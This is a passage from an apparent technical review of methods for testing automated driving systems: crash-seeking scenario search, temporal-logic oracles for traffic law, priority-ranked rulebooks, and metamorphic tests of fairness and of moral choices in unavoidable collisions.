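The 2023 study by Klück and colleagues is more informative, because it also includes combinatorial testing and counts different kinds of failure. The team tested two prototype emergency brakes. All methods used the same model of the environment and about the same number of tests, except for an additional combinatorial set that covered triples. The team distinguished five kinds of crash: a collision with the vehicle ahead, and a front or side collision with either of two pedestrians. "Front" and "side" refer to where the car struck the box around the pedestrian.

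The figures for random and search-based testing are averages over ten repetitions, calculated from the team's results for each repetition:

| Method | Tests | Brake 1: crashes | Brake 1: kinds of crash | Brake 2: crashes | Brake 2: kinds of crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 978 | 39 | 2.8 | 34 | 3.1 |
| Search-based | about 970 | 198 | 3.3 | 397 | 3.4 |
| Combinatorial, pairs | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
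| Combinatorial, triples | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

Search-based testing clearly finds the most crashes, but many of them are nearly identical. On Brake 1, nearly all involved the first pedestrian, who came from the right and was sometimes hidden by parked vehicles or outside the radar's field of view. The second pedestrian came from the left, had further to walk and was easier to detect. Klück and colleagues think the algorithm found the easy crashes first and kept generating similar scenarios, so it rarely tried others. On Brake 2, none of the ten searches found a frontal crash with the second pedestrian.

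The number of crashes a search finds also depends on luck. The ten searches on Brake 2 found between 109 and 661 crashes each, so a developer who runs only one could get a very misleading impression of the brake. However many searches are run, the share of tests that end in a crash does not measure how often crashes would happen on the road, because the algorithm picks dangerous scenarios on purpose.

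The evidence for combinatorial testing is good but weaker than the table suggests. On Brake 1, the array covering all pairs found no more crashes than random testing, which already covered about 80% of the pairs. It found more kinds of crash on both brakes, but the team ran only one array of each strength, and another might have done better or worse.

The set that covered triples found everything, but it was about 22 times as large. With Brake 1, the car hit the vehicle ahead in 2 of the set's 21,418 tests and in 1 of 9,780 random tests. These rates are about the same, so the set may have found this kind of crash only because it was larger. The gain looks real for crashes with the second pedestrian, because the set produced 246 of them on Brake 1 and the rate in random testing would predict about 22.

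Combinatorial testing is also more informative than search when nothing fails. If every test in a strength-2 array passes, the tester knows that no pair of values in the model is enough to cause a crash whatever the other values are. A search that finds no failures may have missed some. In earlier studies of ordinary software, testing combinations of up to six parameters was enough to reveal all faults, but nobody knows the corresponding number for driving systems.

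Klück and colleagues sensibly suggest random testing early on, when failures are common, search-based testing during development, and combinatorial testing for the final assessment. About one random scenario in 25 to 30 led to a crash with these brakes, so a developer who wants only a first failure to work on will soon find one. Wotawa also notes that random testing is sometimes quicker than a search and takes almost no extra effort. A search becomes more useful as failures become rarer, provided that near misses still guide it towards them.

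### Changing the scenario while the car drives

The genetic algorithm sets up a scenario, runs it to the end and then alters the starting conditions, so it can fail to make use of a near miss in the middle of a long drive. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents a tool called Foresee that starts from drives without a failure. It finds the moments when another road user came close to the car or crossed its path, cuts out a short section around each one, and reruns it with a small change, such as replacing a slow vehicle with a faster one.

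The team ran 34,416 simulations. Foresee found 2.3 times as many failures as a version that chose the moments at random, and found them 2.5 times as fast. Both versions cut up and altered existing drives, so this comparison, unlike the one on emergency brakes, measures only the value of choosing the right moments.

Other tools use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In these tools, the program controls part of the car's environment and earns a reward when the car gets into trouble. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on testing driving systems, describes several of them. One trains a simulated pedestrian to cause collisions. The pedestrian observes the car's position and motion, then chooses a direction and speed, so it can respond if the car slows down.

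MORLOT, another tool in the review, tests a car against several requirements at once, which might include avoiding collisions and keeping to the speed limit. During the drive, it identifies which requirement the car is closest to breaking, leaving out any that the car has already broken. It then uses what it has learned to choose a change in the environment that should push the car closer to breaking that requirement. A search can also target violations of the law directly, as LawBreaker does with traffic rules.

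The review gives no figures for how these tools compare with random testing. The practitioners who took part wanted a common framework for comparing methods, and without one it is hard to say whether the tools' added complexity is justified.

### Grammars and language models

Two papers from 2026 try to make scenarios easier to write and to read. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses a *grammar*, a set of rules for building valid descriptions. The basic rule defines a scenario as an actor, an environment and a behaviour, and further rules list the options for each. An evolutionary algorithm recombines these options. Every scenario is well formed, and an engineer can see what it contains. The fitness function rewards scenarios that produce unnecessary braking, as well as those that produce collisions or late braking.

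The team applied this to a braking system with one vision network and a conventional controller in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The system detected adults fairly reliably but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. Earlier evidence that children are at greater risk came from perception models alone. This test also included the brake, although the system was much simpler than a real car's.

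The failures also led the team to retrain the network on 1,000 labelled images of child pedestrians. In normal weather, the collision rate in the scenarios that had failed then fell from 100% to 0%. Separately, the team made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%, which reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs.

It is less clear how much the evolutionary search contributed. In the reported experiments, the team varied only one condition at a time, such as the pedestrian's size or the fog. An engineer who already suspected a problem with children could have run the same tests without a search.

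*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes using language models to test drones. A developer might ask for a search-and-rescue flight through a forested canyon with wind and poor satellite positioning. The model drafts a structured scenario and converts it into a format the simulator can run. If the drone loses track of the missing person near dense foliage, the model suggests an explanation and new tests, perhaps with stronger gusts or a different path for the person.

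A language model might suggest conditions that the engineers forgot to include in their model of the environment, which neither a covering array nor a genetic algorithm can do. But AutonomyLens is an early design without experimental results. The paper warns that the language model may invent explanations or misread scenarios, and it calls for developers to review everything the language model produces.

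### What practitioners thought of the scenarios

Song and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at one car company. The practitioners named their main problems in testing, and the researchers selected and summarised 17 relevant papers for them. Sixteen of the papers were about generating critical scenarios.

The practitioners thought most of the methods were relevant but often doubted that the results were realistic. They found MORLOT's scenarios hard to interpret and said looking only for broken requirements could produce unrealistic situations. They raised similar doubts about a second reinforcement-learning tool. They also questioned a method that alters individual pixels in the camera image, because it was unclear whether a real camera would ever record such changes.

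The practitioners were more positive about scenarios they could connect to real driving. In one paper, a pedestrian wore a T-shirt with a pattern designed to confuse the car. The practitioners called this highly relevant because they had seen real systems miss pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background. They also valued a method that calculates the hardest situations a car could still handle safely, given its braking distance and acceleration.

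These opinions come from practitioners at one company who read short summaries and didn't run the tools, but their objection is serious. A search that is rewarded for crashes can return absurd ones. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If a simulated pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, the car will hit her whatever the software does, and the developer learns nothing about how to improve the brake.

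### Plausibility constraints and what they exclude

Testers can add constraints to exclude such scenarios from the results. Bennaceur and colleagues count a failure only if the trace breaks a requirement and the scenario is admissible, meaning physically plausible and within the system's intended operating conditions. They treat 50% fog as admissible and extreme fog as outside those conditions.

The constraints vary widely in strictness. Naziri and Stocco regard Foresee's changes as realistic because the simulator allows them. This is a weak test, since Foresee can give a nearby vehicle any steering angle the simulator accepts, including one that makes it swerve violently. A stricter method, reviewed by Song and colleagues, learns from recorded traffic how natural a scenario is and searches for scenarios that are both natural and risky.

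Stricter constraints can also exclude real dangers. A filter that learns from recorded traffic will tend to give low scores to anything rare, and many serious accidents are rare combinations of events. Such a filter might well have rejected a scenario like the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, in which a woman was walking a bicycle across a dark road away from a crossing. Removing every unavoidable collision is reasonable for testing the brake, but it also removes the cases in which testers would examine whom the car hits.

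Limits on the intended conditions are easier to abuse. If a car fails in thick fog, the developer can declare thick fog out of scope, which removes the failure from the results without changing the car. That is legitimate only if something stops the car from driving itself in thick fog. Bennaceur and colleagues allow developers to revise the stated conditions after a failure, and acknowledge that their method can find only failures that the grammar and the filter let through.

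If testers build the filter into the generator, nobody sees the scenarios it excludes. Applying it after the simulation takes more simulation time, but it lets testers keep the rejected failures and have someone check a sample for scenarios that could happen on a real street.

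## How can a test tell that a written rule has been broken?

A program can check whether a car broke a traffic rule if someone first rewrites the rule as a formula about measurable things, such as the car's speed or the colour of a light. The program then evaluates the formula on the recorded data from each test run. Writing the formula is easy for a speed limit, but many other rules are vague, or permit something instead of requiring it, so whoever writes the formula has to make decisions that the law left open. Even with a correct formula, a car can be judged unfairly, because drivers sometimes have to break one rule to obey a more important one.

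### From a sentence of law to a formula

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) describe *LawBreaker* as the first tool that generates tests in which a driving system breaks traffic law. They used it to test two versions of Baidu's Apollo against China's road traffic regulations.

To turn a rule into a test oracle, the team first chose variables that describe the road from the driver's point of view, such as the car's speed, the colour of the light ahead, and whether a stop line is within a given distance. None of these variables refers to a particular map, so the same formula works at every junction.

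Some of these variables already contain a legal judgement. For example, one is true when a pedestrian with right of way is ahead. The program looks for a pedestrian in the area in front of the car, then treats that person as likely to cross if the nearest crossing is within a distance that a programmer chose.

The team then wrote each rule in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

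- **always** φ means that φ holds at every moment of the trace.
- **eventually** φ means that φ holds at some moment. With a time limit, it can say "within the next two steps".
- φ **until** ψ means that φ keeps holding up to the moment when ψ becomes true.

A speed limit of 80 km/h becomes "always (speed < 80)". Article 38 of the Chinese regulations, on traffic lights, is harder. In the paper's English translation, its clause on yellow lights says only that "vehicles that have crossed the stop line can continue to pass". The team turned this into two conditions that must always hold:

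1. If the light is yellow and the car is at the stop line or already in the junction, then eventually, within two time steps, speed > 0.5 km/h.
2. If the light is yellow and the stop line is at most 3.5 units of distance ahead but the car has not reached it, then eventually, within three time steps, speed < 0.5 km/h.

### How far a trace is from breaking the rule

A search for violations, like a search for crashes, needs a score for each run. Signal temporal logic provides one, the *robustness value*, which is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when it breaks it. The calculation starts from the simplest statements and works outwards:

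| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| speed < 80 | 80 − speed, at that moment |
| not φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ | the smallest value of φ over the period |
| eventually φ | the largest value of φ over the period |

In Sun and colleagues' example, the limit is 80 km/h and the car reaches a top speed of 85. The smallest value of 80 − speed is −5, so the car broke the rule by 5 km/h. A car with a top speed of 78 would score +2, and one with a top speed of 60 would score +20. LawBreaker scores the opposite formula, "eventually (speed > 80)", which gives +5 for the same drive, so a higher number in that paper means a worse breach.

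The same method works for the yellow light. Suppose a car is standing at the stop line when the light turns yellow, and its speed over the three time steps starting then is 0, 0.1 and 0.3 km/h. Subtracting 0.5 from each speed gives −0.5, −0.4 and −0.2. "Eventually" takes the largest, −0.2, so the car has broken the first condition by 0.2 km/h.

Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so where the limit is 80 km/h, a car that reaches 85 for a second scores the same as one that drives at 85 for an hour. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) suggests measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the greatest excess. The choice of measure can change which of two drives counts as worse. Suppose one drive spends 2 seconds above the limit and peaks at 85, while another spends a minute above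 it and peaks at 81. The first is worse by robustness, but the second is worse when time is multiplied by excess, because it scores 60 × 1 = 60 and the first scores 2 × 5 = 10.

### Searching for every way to break a rule

There is often more than one way to break a rule, and LawBreaker derives them from the formula. For example, a trace breaks a rule of the form "always (if a or b, then c)" if at some moment a is true without c, or b is true without c. The tool treats these as two separate targets. For the yellow-light clause, it derives three: the car waits at the stop line, it waits inside the junction, or it fails to stop before the line. The rules tested gave 82 targets in total.

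A genetic search then tries to reach each target. It starts with 20 random scenarios and runs for 20 further generations, for a total of 420 tests. For each target not yet reached, it keeps the scenario that came closest, and it breeds new scenarios from the ones it kept. Unlike Klück and colleagues' searches, the tool drops a target once a run reaches it and concentrates on the others.

Sun and colleagues found 60 relevant rules in the regulations and could express 57 of them as formulas. The exceptions included a duty to obey ferry staff and a priority rule for mountain roads, both too vague to formalise. They could test only 24 rules, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings and traffic lights with arrows. They could not test any of the 12 highway rules.

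Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules. In one run it hesitated at a yellow light for so long that it crossed on red. It also drove fast in heavy rain and fog, and it hit a turning bus while trying to overtake it. The formulas caught violations in many of the other runs that an oracle checking only for collisions would have passed.

The search contributed less. Over four runs in each of three road situations, it reached on average between 16 and 25 of the 82 targets, depending on the situation and the version of Apollo. The same number of random tests reached between 15 and 24. The search outperformed random testing by between 3% and about 25%. Most of these violations were easy to cause once somebody had written down what to look for.

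### Thresholds and permissions

The law doesn't specify how soon a car must move off or what speed counts as stopping. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they had to choose these numbers, which users of the tool can change. The numbers chosen can determine whether a car passes the test. For example, the second yellow-light condition treats 3.5 units as a safe stopping distance at any speed. If the unit is a metre, a car doing 50 km/h that is 3 metres from the line when the light changes must stop, although it needs about 12 metres to do so. If the car carries on, as a sensible driver would, it breaks the rule under this formula.

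Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) say in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that formal language removes the ambiguity of ordinary wording. It does so only because whoever writes the formula picks one meaning. Testers could at least measure how much the verdicts depend on that choice. Without running new simulations, they could evaluate the recorded traces again with other thresholds and report which verdicts change.

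A more serious problem is that some of the formulas turn permissions into duties. The yellow-light clause says that cars past the line *can* continue, but the formula fails a car that doesn't. The same happens with the green-light clause, which, in translation, allows vehicles to pass and forbids turning vehicles to hinder pedestrians or traffic going straight on. The published formula says that if the light is green and nobody with right of way is ahead, the car must move within two steps. It requires nothing when a pedestrian is crossing, so a turning car could force her to jump back without breaking the formula, although a car that waits too long at an empty junction does break it.

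A developer would want to know about a car waiting at a green light, which Sun and colleagues list under "inefficiency", but waiting doesn't breach the clause as they translate it, so "14 broken laws" overstates what the tests found. Such mistakes are easy to overlook. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret formulas in signal temporal logic, so a lawyer asked to approve one might not notice that a "may" has become a "must".

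### What LawBreaker's accidents show

The paper also reports 173 tests that caused accidents, 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with Apollo 6.0. In its summary of the results, a rule counts as leading to accidents if an accident and a breach of the rule occurred in the same run. But the breach may not have caused the accident. A car might fail to signal a turn and then, half a minute later, hit something for an unrelated reason.

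Sun and colleagues attribute the higher number for version 6.0 to its use of deep learning to make decisions, which they say makes it drive more aggressively. This is plausible, since version 6.0 also broke two more rules than version 5.0. But the difference between 77 and 96 is small enough to be due to chance, and no experiment changed only the learned part.

The vision system was not part of the test. Apollo's perception software was still under development, so the team followed the vendor's advice and gave the car the true positions of all vehicles and pedestrians from the simulator. The test therefore could not have found failures to detect children like those that Bennaceur and colleagues reported. The violations it found come from the rest of the system, or from delays between the system and the simulator. The team repeated each reported problem at least three times to guard against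 one-off results.

### Weighting the laws by risk

LawBreaker treats a forgotten turn signal and a red light as equally good finds. *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directs the search towards the more dangerous violations. A language model reads official penalty rules and driver-training material and gives each violation two scores from 0 to 4, one for severity and one for how often it occurs. The weight is

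w = severity × occurrence / 4.

The tool multiplies the weight by the robustness value to get a reward. It then trains a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to write scenarios with high rewards. Chi and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0 on four kinds of junction, using 81 formulas based on Chinese traffic law.

ROMAN produced violations of every formula. LawBreaker missed 4 to 9 formulas on each kind of junction, and ABLE, another tool for producing traffic-law violations, missed up to 3. At a junction of two-way roads, ROMAN's scenarios contained 6.41 violations on average, compared with 5.94 for ABLE and 4.11 for LawBreaker. A version of ROMAN without the weights produced violations of fewer high-risk laws, so the weights seem to work as intended.

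The time comparison is less fair. ROMAN learned from 12,800 scenarios that LawBreaker generated. At the paper's reported 87 seconds per simulation, running them one after another would take almost 13 days. ROMAN's stated training time of two to four hours doesn't appear to include these simulations.

Chi and colleagues had a senior traffic police officer, two developers of driving systems and two test engineers review the weights, but don't report how often these five agreed with the model or with each other. In a second check, four language models produced very similar rankings, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.95, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of model. The agreement between models is weak evidence that the weights are right, because all four had the same documents and scoring instructions.

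The formula for the weight is also questionable. Chi and colleagues want to find rare but critical violations, yet multiplying by occurrence gives rare ones less weight. A violation with the maximum severity of 4 and an occurrence of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. One with severity 2 and occurrence 2 gets a weight of 1, although it is half as severe. Frequency matters for estimating total harm on the road, but a tester who wants to find rare disasters should probably leave it out.

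The expert review also did not cover the formulas, which are similar to LawBreaker's and have some of the same problems. For example, the formula for the article that lets cars turn right on red requires them to speed up and turn. Chi and colleagues name five laws for which only ROMAN found violations at certain junctions. One of these laws says that vehicles past the stop line "may proceed on yellow", which is a permission and so cannot be broken.

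### Letting language models translate the rules

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and every country has its own rules. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn the text of a rule directly into a test. Its tests are metamorphic, meaning they compare what a driving network does before and after a change to the scene. A rule about stopping at red lights becomes "given that the car approaches an intersection, when a red light is added, then the car should slow down". Three language models each draft a version, and an automatic check selects the one that fits the rule best.

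Liang and colleagues applied this to 38 German and 72 Californian rules. Unlike the two teams that used signal temporal logic, they asked people to compare each translation with the original rule. Three experts in metamorphic testing rated 93.3% of the German translations and 94.4% of the Californian ones as correct. The experts agreed almost perfectly on the Californian rules but only moderately on the German ones.

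They found one translation that required a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which is wrong if the car is already driving at 40. Another required a car to keep its current speed when a green light appears, which is wrong if it is standing still. Liang and colleagues reply that a later step selects only recordings that suit the relation, such as cars driving above the posted limit.

Selecting recordings doesn't solve the problem with red lights, because the law requires the car to stop and the tool has no term for stopping. Its only terms for the car's behaviour are "slow down", "turn left", "turn right" and "keep current". A network that slows from 50 to 40 km/h at a red light can therefore pass the test. In one red-light case, the network slowed down and the test reported no violation, but human judges expected the car to stop.

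A correct translation also doesn't guarantee a usable test. The tool edits an image from a recorded drive, for example by adding a pedestrian, and generates a short video from it. Automatic checks accepted only 41% of the German tests and 48% of the Californian ones, mostly because the intended change didn't show up properly in the image. The team then tested six driving networks offline, comparing the speeds and steering angles the networks predicted for the videos.

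To check the verdicts, Liang and colleagues showed 118 of the accepted tests to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the network's response was reasonable:

| | Drivers saw a violation | Drivers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| **Test reported a violation** | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| **Test reported none** | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The test and the drivers agreed in 66.2% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A third of the violations the test reported looked acceptable to the drivers, and the test missed about two fifths of the violations they saw. The drivers are an imperfect standard, because they agreed only fairly well with each other and some did not object when a car failed to slow down in snow. A developer could use the test's verdicts to decide which cases to look at, but not to certify that a car obeys the law.

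### When obeying one rule means breaking another

All the oracles described so far check each rule separately. If a car crosses a double solid line to avoid hitting something, they report a violation, and a developer who changed the car to prevent this might make it more dangerous. One solution is to write every exception into the formula, but Halder and colleagues point out that listing all combinations of conflicting rules is often impractical.

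Censi and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy, proposed ranking the rules by priority. In their *rulebooks*, each rule is a function that scores a run zero if the car complied and higher the more it broke the rule. Avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind the double line, so crossing the line is the better choice when it prevents a crash.

In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) turned such a ranking into a test oracle. A run that breaks no rules passes. If a run breaks a rule, a program looks for a better run among those the car could physically have made, and the original run fails if the program finds one. The program compares two runs by the most important rule each broke. The run whose rule ranks lower is better. If the two rules have equal rank, the run with the lower score is better.

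In one of their simulated cases, a car has to get past two parked vehicles, a moving vehicle and two pedestrians. The team drew a path by hand as the run to be judged, and the program calculated two alternatives. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the most important rule is on the left:

| Run | Distance to pedestrians | Distance to moving vehicles | Staying in lane | Minimum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
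| Drawn by hand | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Moves partly out of its lane | 0 | 0 | 0.124 | 0.111 |
| Stays in lane and slows down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.646 |

The hand-drawn run fails because it passes too close to a pedestrian and the program found a run that doesn't. The best run is the one that slows down. It has the highest single score in the table, but it ranks above the run that leaves its lane because it breaks only the rule on minimum speed, which has the lowest priority.

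A simpler method is to add up the scores. With equal weights, the totals are 0.46, 0.235 and 0.646, so the car that came too close to a pedestrian would rank above the one that only drove slowly. Different weights could correct this case, but Halder and colleagues note that the right weights vary between scenarios and take a lot of work to tune. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats weighting as the special case in which all rules are equally important.

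A disadvantage of strict ranking is that no benefit on a lower rule, however large, can justify even a small breach of a higher one. In another of Xiao and colleagues' cases, the best run under their ranking stays stopped behind a parked vehicle, because staying in the lane outranks keeping up speed. They thought this might be undesirable and relaxed the lane rule by hand so that the car could drive round. A person can do that for one example, but an automatic oracle would have failed the car for overtaking.

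The method can also be too demanding. A car fails even if the alternative is only slightly better. In one case, the hand-drawn run scored 0.682 on minimum speed and failed because the program scored 0.539. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail far too many runs, and suggest a "provisional pass" followed by closer examination. The program also has everyone's exact position, whereas a real car has to rely on its sensors. A breach that was avoidable with perfect information may have been reasonable given the car's sensor data.

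Test designers must also decide how to treat ties. In the 2021 conference paper, two runs with the same score on the most important broken rule count as equal, even if one of them also broke several minor rules. The later version, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), then compares the runs on the less important rules, which is better.

The hardest part is deciding how to rank the rules. Censi and colleagues allow some pairs of rules to remain unranked. If staying in the lane and keeping clear of obstacles are unranked, the rulebook doesn't determine whether a car should squeeze past an obstacle inside its lane or cross the line to leave more room. That freedom is useful to a developer, but a test oracle sometimes has to choose between two such runs, so Xiao and colleagues require that, in every pair of rules, one outranks the other or both rank equally.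 Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after public debate and let developers settle the rest, in which case developers would also decide part of the standard by which testers judge the car.

Some of these choices involve more than traffic law. Censi and colleagues describe a car that must hit either an object in its lane or an oncoming vehicle in the opposite lane. They give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by somebody else, so the car hits the object. In a similar experiment with other vehicles, the car chose a different path when the two kinds of collision had equal rank. The rule about fault keeps the car from being blamed, but it doesn't take into account which collision would hurt more people.

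## How can a test judge moral conduct when people disagree about the right answer?

Testers can sometimes judge moral conduct without knowing the right answer, by comparing how a system treats two people who differ only in something that should not matter, such as race. When people disagree about what should matter, testers have to choose a moral standard. The best they can then do is state it precisely and show how the verdict changes under other standards. They can also ask people to judge the system, but how it talks may influence the judges more than what it does.

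### Comparing a system with itself

Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs for related inputs. Wotawa illustrates it with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the value of sin(1.3) still knows that sin(x) = sin(x + 2π), so the program should return the same number for 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π. If the two results differ, at least one is wrong.

The relation checks only whether the outputs are consistent, so a program that returns 0.5 for every number would also pass. Similarly, a chatbot that insults everybody equally will pass a test that changes only the user's race.

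In 2019, Bozic and Wotawa proposed relations of this kind for chatbots. Replacing a word with a synonym should often leave the answer unchanged, and in some conversations so should reordering the sentences. Wotawa later suggested changing the user's race or sex, which requires very little moral theory. The tester needs to know only that career advice shouldn't depend on whether the user is a man or a woman, not what good advice is. Wotawa reports no results for this use of the method.

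### Measuring discrimination in decisions

Software engineers had already applied the same idea to programs that make decisions about people. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes a tool called Themis, which generates imaginary people, changes one or more of their characteristics and counts how often the program's decision changes.

Their example is a bank's program that approves or rejects loans. One measure of its fairness is *group discrimination*, the difference between groups' approval rates. If 30% of applicants under 40 get a loan and 40% of older applicants do, the score is 10%. Themis also measures *causal discrimination*, the share of applicants for whom changing only a chosen characteristic, such as age, changes the decision.

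These two measures can give opposite results. Suppose the bank lends only to green applicants who live in cities and purple applicants who live in the country, and half of each group lives in cities. The bank approves 50% of each group, so the group score is 0%. But changing an applicant's colour always reverses the decision, so the causal score is 100%.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 programs that predicted people's income or credit rating, 12 of which used methods designed to avoid discrimination. One of the 12, a decision tree designed not to discriminate by gender, had a group score of 0.52% for gender but a causal score of 11.27%. Its causal score for race, which its designers had not tried to control, was 38.40%.

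When Themis could change gender, marital status and race together, the same program's score rose to 77.2%. Galhotra and colleagues take this as a sign that a program can look fair overall and still discriminate heavily within subgroups. That may be true, but part of the increase comes from how the score is calculated. A person counts towards the score if any permitted change reverses the decision, so permitting more changes can never lower it. Themis uses this to save time. Once the score for a set of characteristics exceeds the limit, Themis skips every larger set that includes them.

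A causal score therefore means little without a list of the characteristics the tester could change. Another program scored 0.05% when the tester could change only race, and 98.1% when the tester could change both race and country of origin.

### When a difference is legitimate

Galhotra and colleagues note that discrimination, as they define it, is "not necessarily bad", since a program that recognises cats has to discriminate between cats and dogs. Treating people differently can also be legitimate. A chatbot should give a man and a woman different answers about which cancer screenings to book, but the same answer about how to ask for a pay rise. The relation that both should get the same answer applies only where the characteristic is irrelevant, and somebody has to decide when it is.

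If a chatbot gives women more advice than men about walking home at night, some people will find it considerate and others patronising. A test can detect the difference in advice, but it can't settle which view is right.

Equal treatment can also produce unequal results. In 2016, Amazon used software to choose the areas where it would offer free same-day delivery. The software did not use race, but it excluded minority neighbourhoods because it used other data that correlated with race. A test that changed only a customer's race would therefore have found nothing. Galhotra and colleagues call such unequal results *apparent discrimination*. To find it, testers have to compare results for groups that resemble the real customers.

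Changing one characteristic at a time can also create applicants who almost never occur in real life. Education depends partly on age, so changing a 50-year-old professor's age to 19 produces a very unusual applicant. A program might handle this applicant strangely without treating any real customer unfairly.

### Language models give more than yes or no

Themis compares decisions, which are either the same or different. A chatbot's answers are harder to compare because their wording nearly always varies. A language model can even answer the same question differently when asked twice, so testers have to decide which differences matter.

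*GenFair* (2025) tests GPT-4 and Llama 3 with *deterministic decoding*, which removes the random choice of words, and compares the tone of the answers. Its relations include removing a sensitive attribute from the prompt, negating one, and replacing all of them. For example, if the original prompt describes a 60-year-old Black woman who asks for help with a loan application, the follow-up prompts could leave out her age, say that she is not Black, or describe a 25-year-old white man instead.

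Deterministic decoding makes it easier to trace a difference in the answers to the changed attribute. But the tester then sees only one of the many answers that users might get if the product chooses words at random. Asking each version of the question 50 times and comparing the two sets of answers would be slower but closer to real use.

The results also depend on the measure used. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests GPT and LLaMA models for bias against combinations of attributes, found that comparing tone was more sensitive to fairness faults than comparing sentiment. This is plausible, because an answer can be positive and still be condescending. But a measure that flags more differences may also flag more harmless ones, so somebody should read a sample of the differences before calling them faults.

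The same paper criticises earlier methods for ignoring where in a sentence the attributes appear. That suggests another relation, in which the tester changes only the order of the attributes. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) also cites metamorphic fairness tests of image generators.

### Four principles for unavoidable collisions

Tang and colleagues apply metamorphic testing to the much more disputed question of whom a car should hit when it can't avoid a collision. They accept that no moral principles for this are universal, but try to find some that nearly everybody shares. They use the German ethics guidelines, two theories of human values, and the Moral Machine, an online survey by the MIT Media Lab. The survey collected millions of answers from 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in imaginary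 accidents.

They arrive at four principles and write each as a formula. Here s is a scenario, π the resulting trace and Pr a probability:

| Principle | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally | Scenarios s₁ and s₂ differ only in protected attributes, such as age or gender | π(s₁) = π(s₂) |
| Protect humans before animals | A human and an animal are both present | Pr(hit human) < Pr(hit animal) |
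| Minimise casualties | Lane 1 contains fewer people than lane 2 | Casualties ≤ number of people in lane 1 |
| Consider who obeys traffic rules | People in lane 1 are breaking the rules and people in lane 2 are not | Pr(hit someone in lane 1) > Pr(hit someone in lane 2) |

Tang and colleagues call all four requirements metamorphic relations, but only the one on equal treatment compares two scenarios. A tester can check the requirement on the number of casualties with a single trace, but needs many runs of the same scenario to check the two on probabilities.

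The formulas also leave out the condition that the collision is unavoidable, so a perfect car violates them as written. If it always stops in time for both the human and the animal, both probabilities are zero, and 0 < 0 is false. Adding the condition easily fixes this. The strict inequality in the formula about traffic rules is harder to justify, because a car violates it if it takes no account of who is crossing illegally and hits both groups equally often.

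The principles can also conflict. Suppose three people are crossing on red in one lane and one person is crossing on green in the other, and the car must hit one group. Minimising casualties means hitting the person who obeyed the law, while the principle about traffic rules favours hitting the three who didn't. Tang and colleagues keep other attributes equal when they compare groups of different sizes, so that test avoids the conflict, but a car on the road could still face it. A ranking like those in Censi and colleagues' rulebooks would resolve the conflict, though someone would still have to choose the ranking.

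### How well the German code supports them

The German ethics commission's 2017 guidelines support some of these principles much better than others. They put human life above animals and property, which closely matches the principle on animals, and they ban discrimination by age or gender, which matches the principle on equal treatment.

The guidelines are more cautious about the number of casualties. They forbid offsetting victims against one another, but allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Tang and colleagues turn what may be justifiable into a requirement for the car, much as LawBreaker's formulas turned permissions into duties.

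The guidelines also state that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the situation, so nobody can fully standardise it or program a morally unquestionable answer. This is hard to reconcile with a test that has a fixed right answer for such cases.

For the principle about traffic rules, Tang and colleagues rely on a survey instead. In its scenario, a girl is crossing on red straight ahead of the car, and an elderly woman is crossing on green in the lane the car could swerve into. Most respondents (86%) chose to go straight on and hit the girl. Tang and colleagues see this as a consensus in favour of people who obey the law, but respondents may just have disliked making the car swerve into somebody. To separate these explanations, the survey also needed a scenario with the woman straight ahead and the girl in the other lane.

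The Moral Machine has a similar weakness as a source of principles. Its respondents preferred to spare humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones, and Tang and colleagues adopt both preferences. Another of the survey's strongest preferences was for sparing the young over the old, but the German code prohibits this and it contradicts the principle of equal treatment. Tang and colleagues follow the code on age, which is defensible but means they didn't choose their principles by popularity alone.

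### A child, an adult and a boar

Tang and colleagues tried their method on the driving system built into VTD, a commercial driving simulator. Their framework takes an existing scenario, changes attributes such as a pedestrian's age or the number of people in a lane, and runs both versions. If the results violate a relation, the framework records a moral issue. Otherwise, it uses the results to choose further changes.

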